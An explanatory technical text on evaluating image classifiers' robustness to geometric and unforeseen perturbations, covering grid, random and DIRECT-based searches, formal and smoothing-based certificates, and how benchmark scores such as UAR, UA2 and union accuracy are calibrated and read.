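When an attack has only a few parameters, an evaluator can search without gradients by running the classifier at many settings and keeping the most damaging one. Grid search, random search and the DIRECT algorithm work this way. They need only the classifier's outputs, so they also work on systems with no usable derivative. Like other attacks, they give only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, while a certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no allowed setting changes the label.

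### Grid search

A grid with m values for each of n parameters has mⁿ points. The table assumes 31 values per parameter, the number Engstrom and colleagues used for the angle, and 400 classifier runs per second. Wang and colleagues ran a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images at roughly that speed with one desktop graphics card.

| Parameters | Grid points | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | under 0.1 seconds |
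| 2 | 961 | 2.4 seconds |
| 3 | 29,791 | 74 seconds |
| 4 | 923,521 | 38 minutes |
| 5 | 28.6 million | 20 hours |
| 6 | 888 million | 26 days |

The 775-point grid of Engstrom and colleagues has only five shifts along each axis. On ImageNet these are 12 pixels apart, so the grid can miss an image that fails only near a shift of 6 pixels. A grid always has a point in a box-shaped failing region that is at least as wide as the grid spacing along every axis, but it may miss a narrower one.

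Whole-pixel shifts are an exception because there are only finitely many of them. A limit of 3 pixels along each axis allows 49 shifts, and a limit of 24 allows 2,401, which take about six seconds to try. If the threat model contains only these shifts, trying them all gives the exact worst case.

The search can stop at the first error, so it runs in full only on images where it finds none. Robust models therefore take the most computation to test.

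### Random tries

If a share p of all settings fools the model on some image, the chance that at least one of k random tries finds such a setting is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Failing share of settings | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
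| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 2,995 |

Engstrom and colleagues found that, for about 10% of the MNIST images a network had classified correctly, at least a fifth of the grid points caused an error. Testing ten grid points at random would find an error for most of those images.

The formula also works in reverse. If 1,000 randomly chosen settings all leave the label unchanged, the evaluator can be 95% confident that less than about 0.3% of all settings change it.

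When failures are narrow in every direction, the number of tries random search needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters, as it does for a grid. Suppose the failing region covers a tenth of each parameter's range. With four parameters, it covers 1/10,000 of the settings. A grid with ten values per parameter is certain to hit it with 10,000 points, whereas random search needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance. But if the failure depends only on the angle, the failing share stays at a tenth however many other parameters there are, and 29 random tries give a 95% chance. The grid would use most of its points to repeat the same ten angles.

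Random tries are also fast enough to use in training. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that training on the worst of ten transformations takes about six times as long as ordinary training. On ImageNet, training on the worst of ten raised accuracy under the grid search to 52.8%, compared with 32.9% for training on single random transformations.

### DIRECT and GeoRobust

Grid search and random search ignore the results of earlier runs. DIRECT, which Jones, Perttunen and Stuckman published in 1993, uses those results to choose the next point to test. GeoRobust, which Wang and colleagues built on DIRECT, searches for the lowest margin ℓ, the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The classifier is wrong when ℓ is negative.

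The algorithm first rescales all parameters so that the allowed set is a box with sides of length one, centred on the unchanged image. It then repeats three steps:

1. Run the classifier at two new points along each of a box's longest sides, a third of the side's length either way from the centre.
2. Cut the box in three along those sides, so that each new box has one tested point at its centre.
3. Select the boxes that could still contain the lowest margin, and divide those next.

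If the margin changes by at most K per unit of distance, the margin inside a box with centre c and half-width σ cannot fall below ℓ(c) − Kσ. K is unknown for a real network, so DIRECT selects every box that has the lowest such bound for *some* value of K, provided that the possible improvement is not negligible. A small K favours boxes with a low margin at the centre, while a large K favours big boxes, where the margin could fall further below its value at the centre.

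For example, suppose the only parameter is a rotation of up to 30° either way, and the margin is 3.0 at −20°, 2.0 at 0° and 1.5 at 20°. The three boxes are equally wide, so the search divides the one with the lowest margin, around 20°. It tests 13.3° and 26.7° and finds margins of 1.8 and 0.9. Among the small boxes, the one around 26.7° now has the lowest margin. Its half-width is 3.3°, so its lower limit is 0.9 − 3.3K. Among the large boxes, the one around 0° has the lowest margin. Its half-width is 10°, so its lower limit is 2.0 − 10K. The large box has the lower limit if K exceeds about 0.165 per degree, and the small box has it if K is less than that, so the search divides both. It leaves the box around −20° for later, because the equally large box around 0° has a lower margin.

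Every round includes at least one of the largest remaining boxes, so the search cannot stay in one region forever. GeoRobust also selects more boxes per round than the original algorithm, because a graphics card can classify a batch of images almost as quickly as a single image.

Wang and colleagues tested it on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 74% clean accuracy, allowing rotations of up to 20°, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and a 10% change of scale. The table gives the remaining accuracy and the average time per image.

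| Parameters searched | GeoRobust | Random tries | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 58%, 2.4 s | 58%, 4.8 s | 58%, 4.7 s |
| Angle and two shifts | 46%, 4.1 s | 51%, 14.4 s | 49%, 29.3 s |
| Angle, two shifts and scale | 46%, 4.5 s | 49%, 19.1 s | 46%, 251.3 s |

With all four parameters, GeoRobust needed about 1,300 classifier runs to match a grid of 100,000 points. With three parameters, it beat a 10,000-point grid, which missed failures on at least 3% of the images. With one parameter, it found no more failures than the simpler methods, so a plain grid is a reasonable choice there.

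#### The convergence rate

Wang and colleagues prove that after T rounds with n parameters, the gap between the lowest margin found and the true minimum is less than

K · (T + 1)^(−1/n)

Halving this limit takes about twice as many rounds with one parameter, 16 times as many with four and 64 times as many with six. After 150 rounds, the limit is 0.007K with one parameter but 0.29K with four, which is too loose to be useful. The theorem therefore does little to explain GeoRobust's good results with four parameters, which come from how well the search works in practice. An evaluator also needs to know K to calculate the limit.

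#### What "verified" means

GeoRobust also reports a lower limit on the margin and counts an image as verified if that limit is above zero. The limit is

ℓ(best centre) − K̂ · (half the sum of the best box's side lengths)

where K̂ is the steepest slope the search has *observed* between tested points, with distances measured in the original parameters. This is an estimate, not a proof, for two reasons. The margin may change faster between the tested points than it does anywhere the search has looked, and the true minimum may lie outside the best box.

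The rotation example shows both problems. After five tests, the steepest observed slope is 0.6 over 6.7°, or 0.09 per degree, and the best box has a half-width of 3.3°. The estimated limit is 0.9 − 0.09 × 3.3 = 0.6, so the image would already count as verified. If the classifier fails only between 4° and 7°, the search has not yet found the failure.

More rounds reduce this risk. In every test on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a single parameter, GeoRobust's verified accuracy equalled the accuracy under a grid of 2,000 points. This supports the estimate in one dimension, though a grid cannot prove it correct. With four parameters on ImageNet, many images remained undecided. One ResNet-50 kept 54.0% accuracy under the search, but only 31.1% of images counted as verified. For Swin, a vision transformer, the figures were 34.6% and 13.2%.

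#### The search area in the landing study

Theau and Ducoffe, who found that APGD failed on their aircraft-landing system, also measured how quickly GeoRobust narrows its search. With roll limited to ±15°, the boxes selected for division covered less than 20% of the range after ten rounds.

They call the other 80% mathematically safe, which goes too far. DIRECT eventually divides every box, so it can return in a later round to a region it skipped. The figure measures how far the search has concentrated, which still helps decide where to run a slow verifier first.

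The convergence guarantee also requires the position error to have a bounded slope. Theau and Ducoffe show that this holds if the same detected runway stays the top candidate and its corners never form an arrangement that the geometric solver cannot handle. They leave out translations because the detector might jump between candidates. But a large enough roll can also make the detector stop detecting the runway, and that jump is among the failures an evaluator most wants to find.

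### Mixed searches

When an attack combines a grid over rotations and shifts with PGD over pixel noise, running PGD at every grid point takes a lot of compute. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, 40 PGD steps at each of 775 points take as long as 93,000 forward passes.

A version that needs less compute evaluates the whole grid without noise, then runs PGD only from the ten settings with the highest loss. This takes about 1,975 forward passes. It can miss a setting that raises the loss little on its own but leaves the image especially vulnerable to noise, so it is worth checking the results against a full search on a few dozen images.

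Gradients can also refine the best grid points. With 31 evenly spaced angles between −30° and 30°, no angle in that range is more than 1° from a grid point. On a 32-pixel image, a 1° turn moves the corners by 0.4 pixels, so the gradient is still informative. On a 299-pixel image, it moves them by 3.7 pixels, and subdividing the interval is safer than following the gradient. The possible gain is modest in either case, since the finer grid that Yang and colleagues tried lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

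### Evolutionary and Bayesian search

Sun and colleagues used evolutionary search to choose the order of colour transformations and gradients to set their strengths. A Bayesian search fits a statistical model to the losses seen so far and next tries the most promising setting according to the model. This makes more sense when each test takes minutes, as in a detailed flight simulator, than for a classifier that takes a few milliseconds, because updating the statistical model may then take longer than running another test.

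Either method might do better than DIRECT on rotations, but there is little evidence of how they perform there. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, cite a Bayesian method for estimating how often a system fails, and note that such methods scale well but give weaker guarantees than a formal proof. Wang and colleagues compared GeoRobust's search only with grid and random search, and Theau and Ducoffe compared it only with APGD and random search.

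### Certificates from bounds on every pixel

A sound certificate never approves an image that some allowed setting would break. To get one for rotations, a verifier needs a description of *all* the rotated images, including those between grid points. DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, builds this description from straight lines. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, explain its three steps:

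1. Rotate the image by a sample of angles and, for each pixel, fit one line below all the sampled values and another above them.
2. Calculate how fast the distance between the pixel's value and each line can change with the angle.
3. Move the lines apart by enough to cover any angle between the samples.

Suppose the distance can change by at most 0.5 per degree, and the program cuts a 1° interval into 250 pieces. Every angle is then within 0.002° of the middle of a piece, so the distance at any angle is at most 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001 less than at the nearest middle. Subtracting 0.001 from the smallest distance measured at the middles therefore makes the line valid at every angle.

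A verifier then propagates the lines through the network layer by layer and checks whether the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. DeepG uses the verifier DeepPoly for this. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses DeepG and DeepPoly to prove instead that every transformation in a region fools a network.

Bounding each pixel with lines works much better than bounding it with a fixed interval. Separate intervals also allow impossible images, in which one pixel takes its value from a −3° rotation and its neighbour from a +3° rotation. Cohen and colleagues compared their tool, Super-DeepG, with a fast interval method on a CIFAR-10 network with no special training for certification. For rotations up to 10°, Super-DeepG certified 65% of images, while the interval method certified at most 23%, even when it split the range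 into steps of two millionths of a degree.

Super-DeepG keeps DeepG's approach but replaces its slow solvers with formulas that a graphics card can evaluate for all pixels at once. For MNIST rotations of up to 30°, both tools certified 98% of images, but DeepG took 211 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.4. The network's clean accuracy was also 98%, so there were no correctly classified images left for an attack to break. An attack that appeared to succeed on a certified image would have to contain a bug or use a different kind of rotation.

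The result depends on splitting the range into small intervals, because the lines fit a short piece of a curve better than a long one. With intervals of 6° instead of 1°, the certified share fell to 86%. A certificate can therefore fail because the bounds are too loose, even when the network isn't vulnerable.

#### Two lines on each side

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) bounds each pixel's curve with two connected line segments above and two below, then passes these bounds to VENUS, a slower but exact verifier. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, the extra segments raised the certified share for rotations from 20% to 48%, with a limit of 30 minutes per image. Compared with DeepG's published MNIST result, the certified share rose from 87.8% to 92.9%, but VENUS with single lines reached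 90.8%, so more than half of the gain came from the verifier.

Their tables also count an image as "falsified" when VENUS finds a counterexample, which may overstate the number of real failures. For shearing on a two-layer network, VENUS falsified 80% of images using single lines as bounds, but proved 26% robust using the tighter segments, so at least 6% of images appear in both groups. For these images, VENUS probably found pixel values that satisfied the looser bounds but that no actual shear produces. An evaluator should find a real parameter setting that fools the network before counting such a case as a failure.

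#### Camera movement

Durand and colleagues extend the method to camera movement in front of a flat object such as a road sign or runway. On an MNIST network, they certified 76% of images when the camera could turn sideways by up to 1°, 25% at 5° and none at 10°. For a runway-visibility classifier, they certified 16% of images with 10 cm of movement and 1% with 1° rotations. They did not split the larger ranges, so loose bounds may explain part of the decline.

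### Certificates from random noise

*TSS* certifies a smoothed classifier, which runs an ordinary network on many randomly altered copies of the image and returns the most likely label. The guarantee does not apply to the ordinary network on its own.

For brightness, contrast, blur and translation, the random alterations are the same kind of change as the attack. This works because two such changes in a row equal a single change with a different parameter. For instance, brightening by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening by 0.3.

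Rotation with interpolation lacks this property, since each turn blurs the image again. *TSS* therefore adds Gaussian pixel noise of standard deviation σ and tests a series of closely spaced angles. If the correct label has probability at least p_A under the noise and every other label has at most p_B, no change with an L2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the smoothed label, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64. If every rotated image in the allowed range lies within that distance of a tested one, the certificate covers all angles. An Lp guarantee at many points thus becomes a guarantee for rotation.

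The probabilities are estimated from samples, so each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence. *TSS* also blackens everything outside a central circle, which removes the effect of the empty corners but changes the test images.

| Certificate | What it proves | Transformations | Largest network tested | Example of time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | No allowed setting changes the label | Rotation, translation, scaling, shearing | Five layers, CIFAR-10 | 40 minutes, CIFAR-10 rotation |
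| Super-DeepG | The same | The same | Seven layers, TinyImageNet | 3.7 seconds, TinyImageNet rotation |
| Batten and colleagues | The same, with tighter bounds | The same | Small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks | 28 seconds, MNIST rotation |
| *TSS* | The smoothed label is stable, with 99.9% confidence | Blur, brightness, contrast, translation, rotation, scaling and some combinations | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20 minutes, ImageNet |

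Only *TSS* reaches full ImageNet images, and smoothing greatly reduces clean accuracy there. Its smoothed model for rotations had 46.2% clean accuracy, compared with 74.4% for the ordinary network. Under the paper's strongest attacks, with rotations of up to 30°, the smoothed model had 37.8% accuracy and the ordinary network had 37.0%.

### Reading the gap

When a certificate and an attack cover the same model and the same transformations, the true worst-case accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. The attack can therefore overestimate worst-case accuracy by at most the difference between the two. The table gives results from *TSS* in percent.

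| Dataset and transformation | Certified | Accuracy under attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, brightness ±40% | 70.0 | 70.4 | 0.4 |
| MNIST, rotation ±50° | 97.4 | 98.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±30° | 63.6 | 69.4 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet, rotation ±30° | 30.4 | 37.8 | 7.4 |
| ImageNet, shifts up to 100 pixels | 50.0 | 69.2 | 19.2 |

For brightness, a stronger search could lower the score by at most 0.4 points, so further effort would gain little. For large shifts, the attack may be missing many failures or the certificate may be too cautious, and we can't tell which from the gap alone.

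A better search can narrow the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack by finding more errors. On the CIFAR-10 models released with *TSS*, GeoRobust and a grid search both reduced accuracy to 66.4% for rotations of up to 30°, three points lower than the original attack did. The comparison is rough because Wang and colleagues measured a clean accuracy 1.4 points below the published figure. GeoRobust also took less than a second per image, which leaves little time for smoothing, so it may have attacked the underlying network instead of the smoothed classifier.

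An ordinary ImageNet network has no comparable certificate for large rotations, but an evaluator can test the search on a small network that Super-DeepG can certify, using the same transformation code and limits. If the gap between the search result and the certified bound is wide, the evaluator has reason to strengthen the search before relying on its ImageNet score. Even if the gap is narrow, the search may work less well on the larger model.

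## Setting the attack strength and reading the resulting scores

Budgets for different attacks have different units, so a larger number does not always mean a stronger attack. For the 2019 version of ImageNet-UA, Kang and colleagues tested each network on the attack it had been trained against. Accuracy was 64.7% under fog with a budget of 8,192, but 1.1% under the JPEG attack with a budget of 2. Evaluators therefore have to calibrate the strengths of attacks before comparing or averaging them. Kang and colleagues did so by using the trained networks as a reference. In the 2023 version, Kaufmann and colleagues fixed one budget per attack and checked that people could still recognise the images.

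### UAR: calibrating against networks that know the attack

The 2019 score is called Unforeseen Attack Robustness, or UAR. For an attack A and six budgets ε₁ to ε₆,

UAR(A) = 100 × Σ Acc(A, εₖ) / Σ ATA(A, εₖ)

Acc is the accuracy of the model being tested. ATA, the adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy a network of a fixed design reaches after training against the same attack. For ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, that design is a ResNet-50. A score near 100 means the model is about as accurate as a ResNet-50 trained against the attack, and a better network could score above 100.

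For the Elastic warping attack, the six ATA values are 85.9, 83.2, 78.1, 75.6, 57.0 and 22.5, which add up to 402.3. A model with accuracies of 80, 70, 50, 30, 10 and 0 has a total of 240 and a UAR of 60.

Summing accuracies across budgets before dividing keeps the score stable. If each budget were scored separately, a model with 3.3% accuracy at the largest JPEG budget, where ATA is 1.1%, would score 300 for that budget. But summing first also gives mild attacks most of the weight. A model that matches the reference at the three smallest Elastic budgets and fails completely at the other three still scores 61.

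Kang and colleagues chose the range of budgets by two rules:

- The smallest budget is the largest ε at which an adversarially trained network does about as well as an ordinary network does on clean images. On ImageNet-100, this means within 3 points of 87%.
- The largest budget is the smallest ε that either pushes the adversarially trained network below 25% accuracy or produces images that confuse people.

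Within this range they tried budgets that doubled each time and kept the six whose ATA values came closest to those for L∞ noise. For Gabor noise, the ten candidates ran from 6.25 to 3,200, and they kept 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600. The match is only approximate. Accuracy is 12.9% at the largest L∞ budget and five times that at the largest fog budget.

Testing a wide range of budgets matters because a narrow range can reverse a conclusion, as Kang and colleagues warned when they announced the metric. One network trained against L2 noise seemed to resist the Elastic attack well at small budgets, but tests at larger budgets showed that its robustness to L2 noise did not carry over to Elastic.

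The mean score, mUAR, averages UAR over L1 noise, Elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor. The table shows results for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100.

| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR for L∞ noise | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞ noise, 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞ noise, 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L2 noise, 2,400/255 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞ 8/255 and L2 2,400/255 together | 76.5 | 80.0 | 50.8 |

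Training against stronger L∞ noise raised the L∞ score by 17 points but lowered the mean score by almost five. An evaluator who tested only L∞ noise would have concluded that the stronger training had helped. Training against both kinds of noise took twice the computation of L2 training and brought almost no improvement.

### UA2: one budget per attack

The 2023 score, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy or UA2, is a plain average over eight attacks:

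UA2 = ⅛ · Σ Acc(A, ε_A)

Kaufmann and colleagues define low, medium and high budgets for each attack and use the medium ones for their main results. UA2 needs no trained reference networks and only eight attack runs per model, compared with 36 for mUAR. The drawback is that a low score on one attack could mean either that the model is weak or that no known model could do much better.

To check the medium budgets, Kaufmann and colleagues paid people to pick the correct label from a list or mark the image as too corrupted. Four people judged each image, and the majority vote determined the result. The last column below covers the remaining images, which were given wrong labels or possibly had tied votes.

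| Images | Correct | Corrupted or ambiguous | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.4% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| Gabor | 93.4% | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| JPEG | 93.4% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Kaleidoscope | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Pixel | 92.6% | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| Elastic | 92.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| Wood | 91.4% | 1.8% | 6.8% |
| Snow | 90.0% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Glitch | 80.2% | 16.0% | 3.8% |

The paper gives an average of 91.2% for attacked images, although its eight rows average 90.8%. By either figure, people lose four or five points and the models lose far more. Glitch is the exception, and people mostly reported that they could not tell what those images showed. With snow and wood, they more often settled on a wrong label or disagreed with one another.

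#### When people fail too

Under Glitch, models misclassify some images that people cannot recognise either, but such images explain only part of the low scores. ConvNeXt-V2-huge has the best score in the main results, 23.8%, which is 56 points below the human score.

Human accuracy is not a strict upper limit on model accuracy either. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 people and 58 vision models on six artificial distortions, including one similar to Glitch but harsher and one resembling Kaleidoscope. The best models matched or beat the best people. An image that a person can't make out may therefore still contain enough information for a model to classify it correctly.

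The cleanest solution is to show people the images that fooled the model and report accuracy with and without the ones people also got wrong. This can change a result considerably. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the best CIFAR-10 model kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, and people also misclassified many of the images that fooled it. Those images were within an Lp limit, so even the standard threat model contains invalid images. *DecisionRobust* (2026) applies common image perturbations to models that answer questions about pictures. Checking the labels lowered the measured attack success rate on every dataset and model, by 12 to 16 points for the five models on its ImajevBench questions.

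The choice of model to attack also affects how distorted the images look to people. Kang and colleagues observed that an attack with a large budget distorts an image more when the model is harder to fool. Images that fooled a weak model may therefore look cleaner than those needed to fool a strong one, and a human study should use images that fooled a strong model.

Another way to calibrate budgets is by how visible the changes are, as Laidlaw and colleagues did. They attacked networks hardened against each attack, then showed people the original and the altered image for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. With about 1,000 answers per attack and budget, they could choose budgets at which people noticed the changes about equally often. This method suits a threat model in which the attacker has to stay unnoticed, but it is less useful for snow or polygons, which anyone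 can see.

### What the 2023 scores show about models

The table gives percentages from Kaufmann and colleagues. The last column is the lowest of the eight accuracies behind each average.

| Model | Clean | L∞ noise, 4/255 | UA2 | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 (snow) |
| Vision transformer, trained on L∞ noise | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 8.1 (kaleidoscope) |
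| ConvNeXt, trained on L∞ noise | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 2.5 (kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-V2, large | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 (JPEG) |
| Swin, base | 85.3 | 0.0 | 15.2 | 0.0 (JPEG) |
| ResNet-50, trained on L2 noise | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 (kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, trained on L∞ noise | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 (kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 78.6 | 0.5 | 6.1 | 0.1 (kaleidoscope) |
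| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 (JPEG, kaleidoscope) |

DINOv2's first place is provisional because a stronger search removed all its apparent robustness to L∞ noise. The table still shows that a model can fail completely against L∞ noise yet do fairly well against other attacks. Modern training methods improve scores even without adversarial examples. CutMix, which pastes parts of training images into one another, raised the ResNet-50's score from 1.6 to 6.1. With about 198 million weights each, ConvNeXt-V2 scored 19.1 and its predecessor scored 10.6. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this gain to self-supervised pretraining and a new normalisation layer.

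They also recommend L2 training over L∞ training as a baseline, because it scored 13.9 versus 10.0 on UA2. The whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack, under which the L2-trained network kept 39.7% accuracy and the L∞-trained one 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, they average 10.2% and 10.4%. Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar gap on ImageNet-100, where JPEG left 56.6% accuracy after L2 training and 10.8% after L∞ training. But in their tests L2 training also did much better against the warping attack stAdv, with 22.8% versus 4.6%. L2 training is a sensible baseline, but the UA2 comparison is weak evidence that it gives broader protection.

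#### Defences against unforeseen attacks

Perceptual adversarial training, or PAT, trains a network on images within a limited perceptual distance of the originals, using the LPIPS distance from the section on choosing parameters. On ImageNet-100, Kaufmann and colleagues measured these UA2 scores:

| Training | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7 | 3.2 |
| L∞ noise | 79.7 | 17.5 |
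| L2 noise | 71.6 | 25.0 |
| PAT | 75.0 | 26.2 |
| PAT with variation regularisation | 69.4 | 29.5 |

Variation regularisation penalises the network when two attacked versions of one image produce very different outputs. It adds 3.3 points here but lowers clean accuracy by 5.6 points. PAT alone beats the best Lp baseline by either 3.6 or 1.2 points, because the paper gives that baseline as 22.6 in its text and 25.0 in its table.

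A similar mismatch affects the CIFAR-10 results for Meta Noise Generation, a method that learns which noise to train on. It scored 51.1. The main text compares this with an Lp baseline of 21.4, but the table it refers to also lists an L∞-trained network at 39.8, and another table lists an L2-trained network at 45.8. The improvement is therefore 29.7, 11.3 or 5.3 points, depending on the baseline. The 5.3-point figure is the fairest because it uses the best ordinary method as the baseline. L∞ training with 50 million generated images scored 51.5, which removes even that lead.

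The 21.4 probably comes from a faulty or mislabelled run. The paper describes this network as trained against L2 noise of size 2, yet its clean accuracy was 95.5%. A network trained against noise half that size reached only 82.3%.

### Random corruptions and optimised attacks rank models differently

ImageNet-C, a widely used test of common corruptions, adds random noise, blur, weather effects and compression to photographs, without adapting these changes to the model. Kaufmann and colleagues compared it with both versions of their eight attacks on six ResNet-50 networks. Lower is better for ImageNet-C error, and higher is better in the other two columns.

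| Training | ImageNet-C error | Accuracy, random settings | UA2, optimised settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 55.2 | 1.6 |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1 | 3.5 |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2 | 3.0 |
| Mixup | 69.2 | 59.9 | 4.8 |
| L2 noise | 89.0 | 43.2 | 13.9 |
| L∞ noise | 85.1 | 40.6 | 10.0 |

AugMix, DeepAugment and Mixup alter or blend the training images without attacking the network. On these figures, the rank correlation with ImageNet-C is 0.89 for the random settings and −0.66 for the optimised ones. Most of the reversal comes from the two adversarially trained networks, which move from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

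The adversarially trained networks do badly under random settings mainly because their clean accuracy is lower. The L2-trained network keeps 77% of its clean accuracy and the L∞-trained one 74%, compared with 73% for the ordinary network, so adversarial training has not made them more sensitive to random changes. They still make more mistakes in total, which matters to someone deploying a camera in ordinary snow. The random column is the relevant one for that user, while the optimised column is relevant to a user who expects an attacker.

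Scores on common corruptions have also become harder to interpret. Li and colleagues found images resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION, a large collection of web images used for training. A model trained on such data may do well because it has already seen blur and compression. On the distortions Li and colleagues created, the scores of nine LAION-trained models had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on older tests.

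This also raises a doubt about whether "unforeseen" attacks are unforeseen for a web-trained model, since its training data probably includes snow and JPEG artefacts, though it is less likely to include perturbations optimised against that model.

### An average can hide the worst attack

UA2 is a model's average accuracy over eight attacks, so it gives the expected accuracy when the attack is picked at random. If an attacker can choose the attack, the relevant figure is the union accuracy, the share of images the model classifies correctly under every attack. Union accuracy can't exceed the model's lowest accuracy under any single attack, so the last column of the model table gives an upper limit for each model. The L2-trained ResNet-50 has a UA2 of 13.9% but classifies at most 0.3% of images correctly under all eight attacks.

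The union can be much lower than the lowest single accuracy, because different attacks may break different images. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) tested CIFAR-10 networks on the eight ImageNet-UA attacks and on L2 noise, L∞ noise, stAdv and ReColorAdv. Its regularisation penalises how much the network's raw scores change under uniform random noise.

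| Training | Average of 12 attacks | Lowest single accuracy | Union of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 noise | 44.3% | 0.8% (stAdv) | 0.1% |
| L∞ noise | 48.7% | 6.3% (stAdv) | 1.3% |
| L2 noise, regularised | 49.2% | 22.6% (pixel) | 6.2% |
| L∞ noise, regularised | 51.6% | 26.6% (pixel) | 8.4% |

The last network correctly classifies at least a quarter of the images under each attack, but only a twelfth of them under all twelve attacks. Readers can't calculate this combined accuracy from published averages, so evaluators should save the result for each image and attack.

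An average can also hide an improvement. Regularising the L∞-trained network raised its union accuracy more than sixfold, while its average over the eight ImageNet-UA attacks fell slightly, from 51.4% to 50.8%. Much of the union gain came from stAdv, which is not one of the eight. Perceptual training shows a similar contrast. On the union of five attacks, Laidlaw and colleagues measured 32.5% accuracy for PAT and 12.3% for L2 training, a gap of 20.2 points, compared with 1.2 points in UA2. The attacks and budgets differ, so only part of that contrast is due to averaging.

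*MultiRobustBench* reports both kinds of score. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Their competitiveness ratio resembles UAR, but they compute it separately at each strength:

CR = 100 × accuracy of the model / accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack

The best average score over the 180 attacks was 67.76, and the best worst-case score was 3.30. The top three models by worst-case score ranked fourth to sixth by average score.

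But adding attacks can only lower the union and worst-case scores, and one excessive budget can bring every model close to zero, where the scores no longer separate good models from bad ones. The worst-case score is therefore meaningful only if the model ought to withstand every listed attack at every listed strength. The average is better for tracking gradual progress, and reporting it next to the union and the separate scores requires no extra evaluation.

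### A defence can fit a public suite

Anyone can download the ImageNet-UA attacks and train on them. Kang and colleagues advise against this, and Kaufmann and colleagues prohibit it, but the incentive to do it is strong. On ImageNet-100, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network against the JPEG attack alone, and it kept 74.8% accuracy under that attack but 0.1% on the union of five attacks. A similar gain on one of the eight attacks in UA2 would add about nine points to the average. An ordinary ResNet-50 would rise from 1.6 to roughly 11, above the L∞-trained network, with almost no general robustness.

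A developer can also overfit to the suite without training on it, by trying many versions of a defence and publishing the one with the best score. Kaufmann and colleagues provide eleven further attacks for such tuning and reserve the main eight for the final test. This helps, although some attacks in the two groups are related. For example, both groups include noise overlays and attacks that move pixels.

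New attacks are a better safeguard. *RobustBench* (2020) invites outside evaluations with attacks designed for a particular defence, to limit over-adaptation to AutoAttack. The 160 attacks in *RenderAttack* can also serve as held-out tests. If a defence's score drops sharply on attacks that appeared after its release, the defence had probably adapted to the older ones.

### How much a weak search distorts a score

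A weak search in one attack has a limited effect on UA2, because an error of eight points in that attack's score changes the average by one point. Even one point can matter when comparing the two leading models, which are less than two points apart. The union is less sensitive, because a failed search inflates it only on images that no other attack breaks.

UAR can hide a weak search, because the same search produces both the numerator and the denominator. If it found nothing against any network, every model would score close to 100. The fog attack shows one of the warning signs from the section on checking the optimiser, because raising its budget from 2,048 to 8,192 lowered ATA only from 68.4% to 64.7%. But Kang and colleagues report a fog UAR of only 15.8 for an ordinary ResNet-50, so the search works on undefended models. ATA probably falls so little because networks can learn to resist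 this kind of fog.

The CIFAR-10 version of the 2023 suite is more concerning. Kaufmann and colleagues set the wood attack to 70 steps of 0.000625, so a parameter that starts at zero can move by at most 0.044. That is less than the medium limit of 0.05 and less than half the high limit of 0.1. Random starting values may make up the difference for some parameters. In the 2025 tests by Dai and colleagues, which used the suite's default settings, accuracy under the wood attack was between 63% and 74%, higher than under most other attacks. Longer runs would show whether the networks resist wood grain or the search stops too soon.

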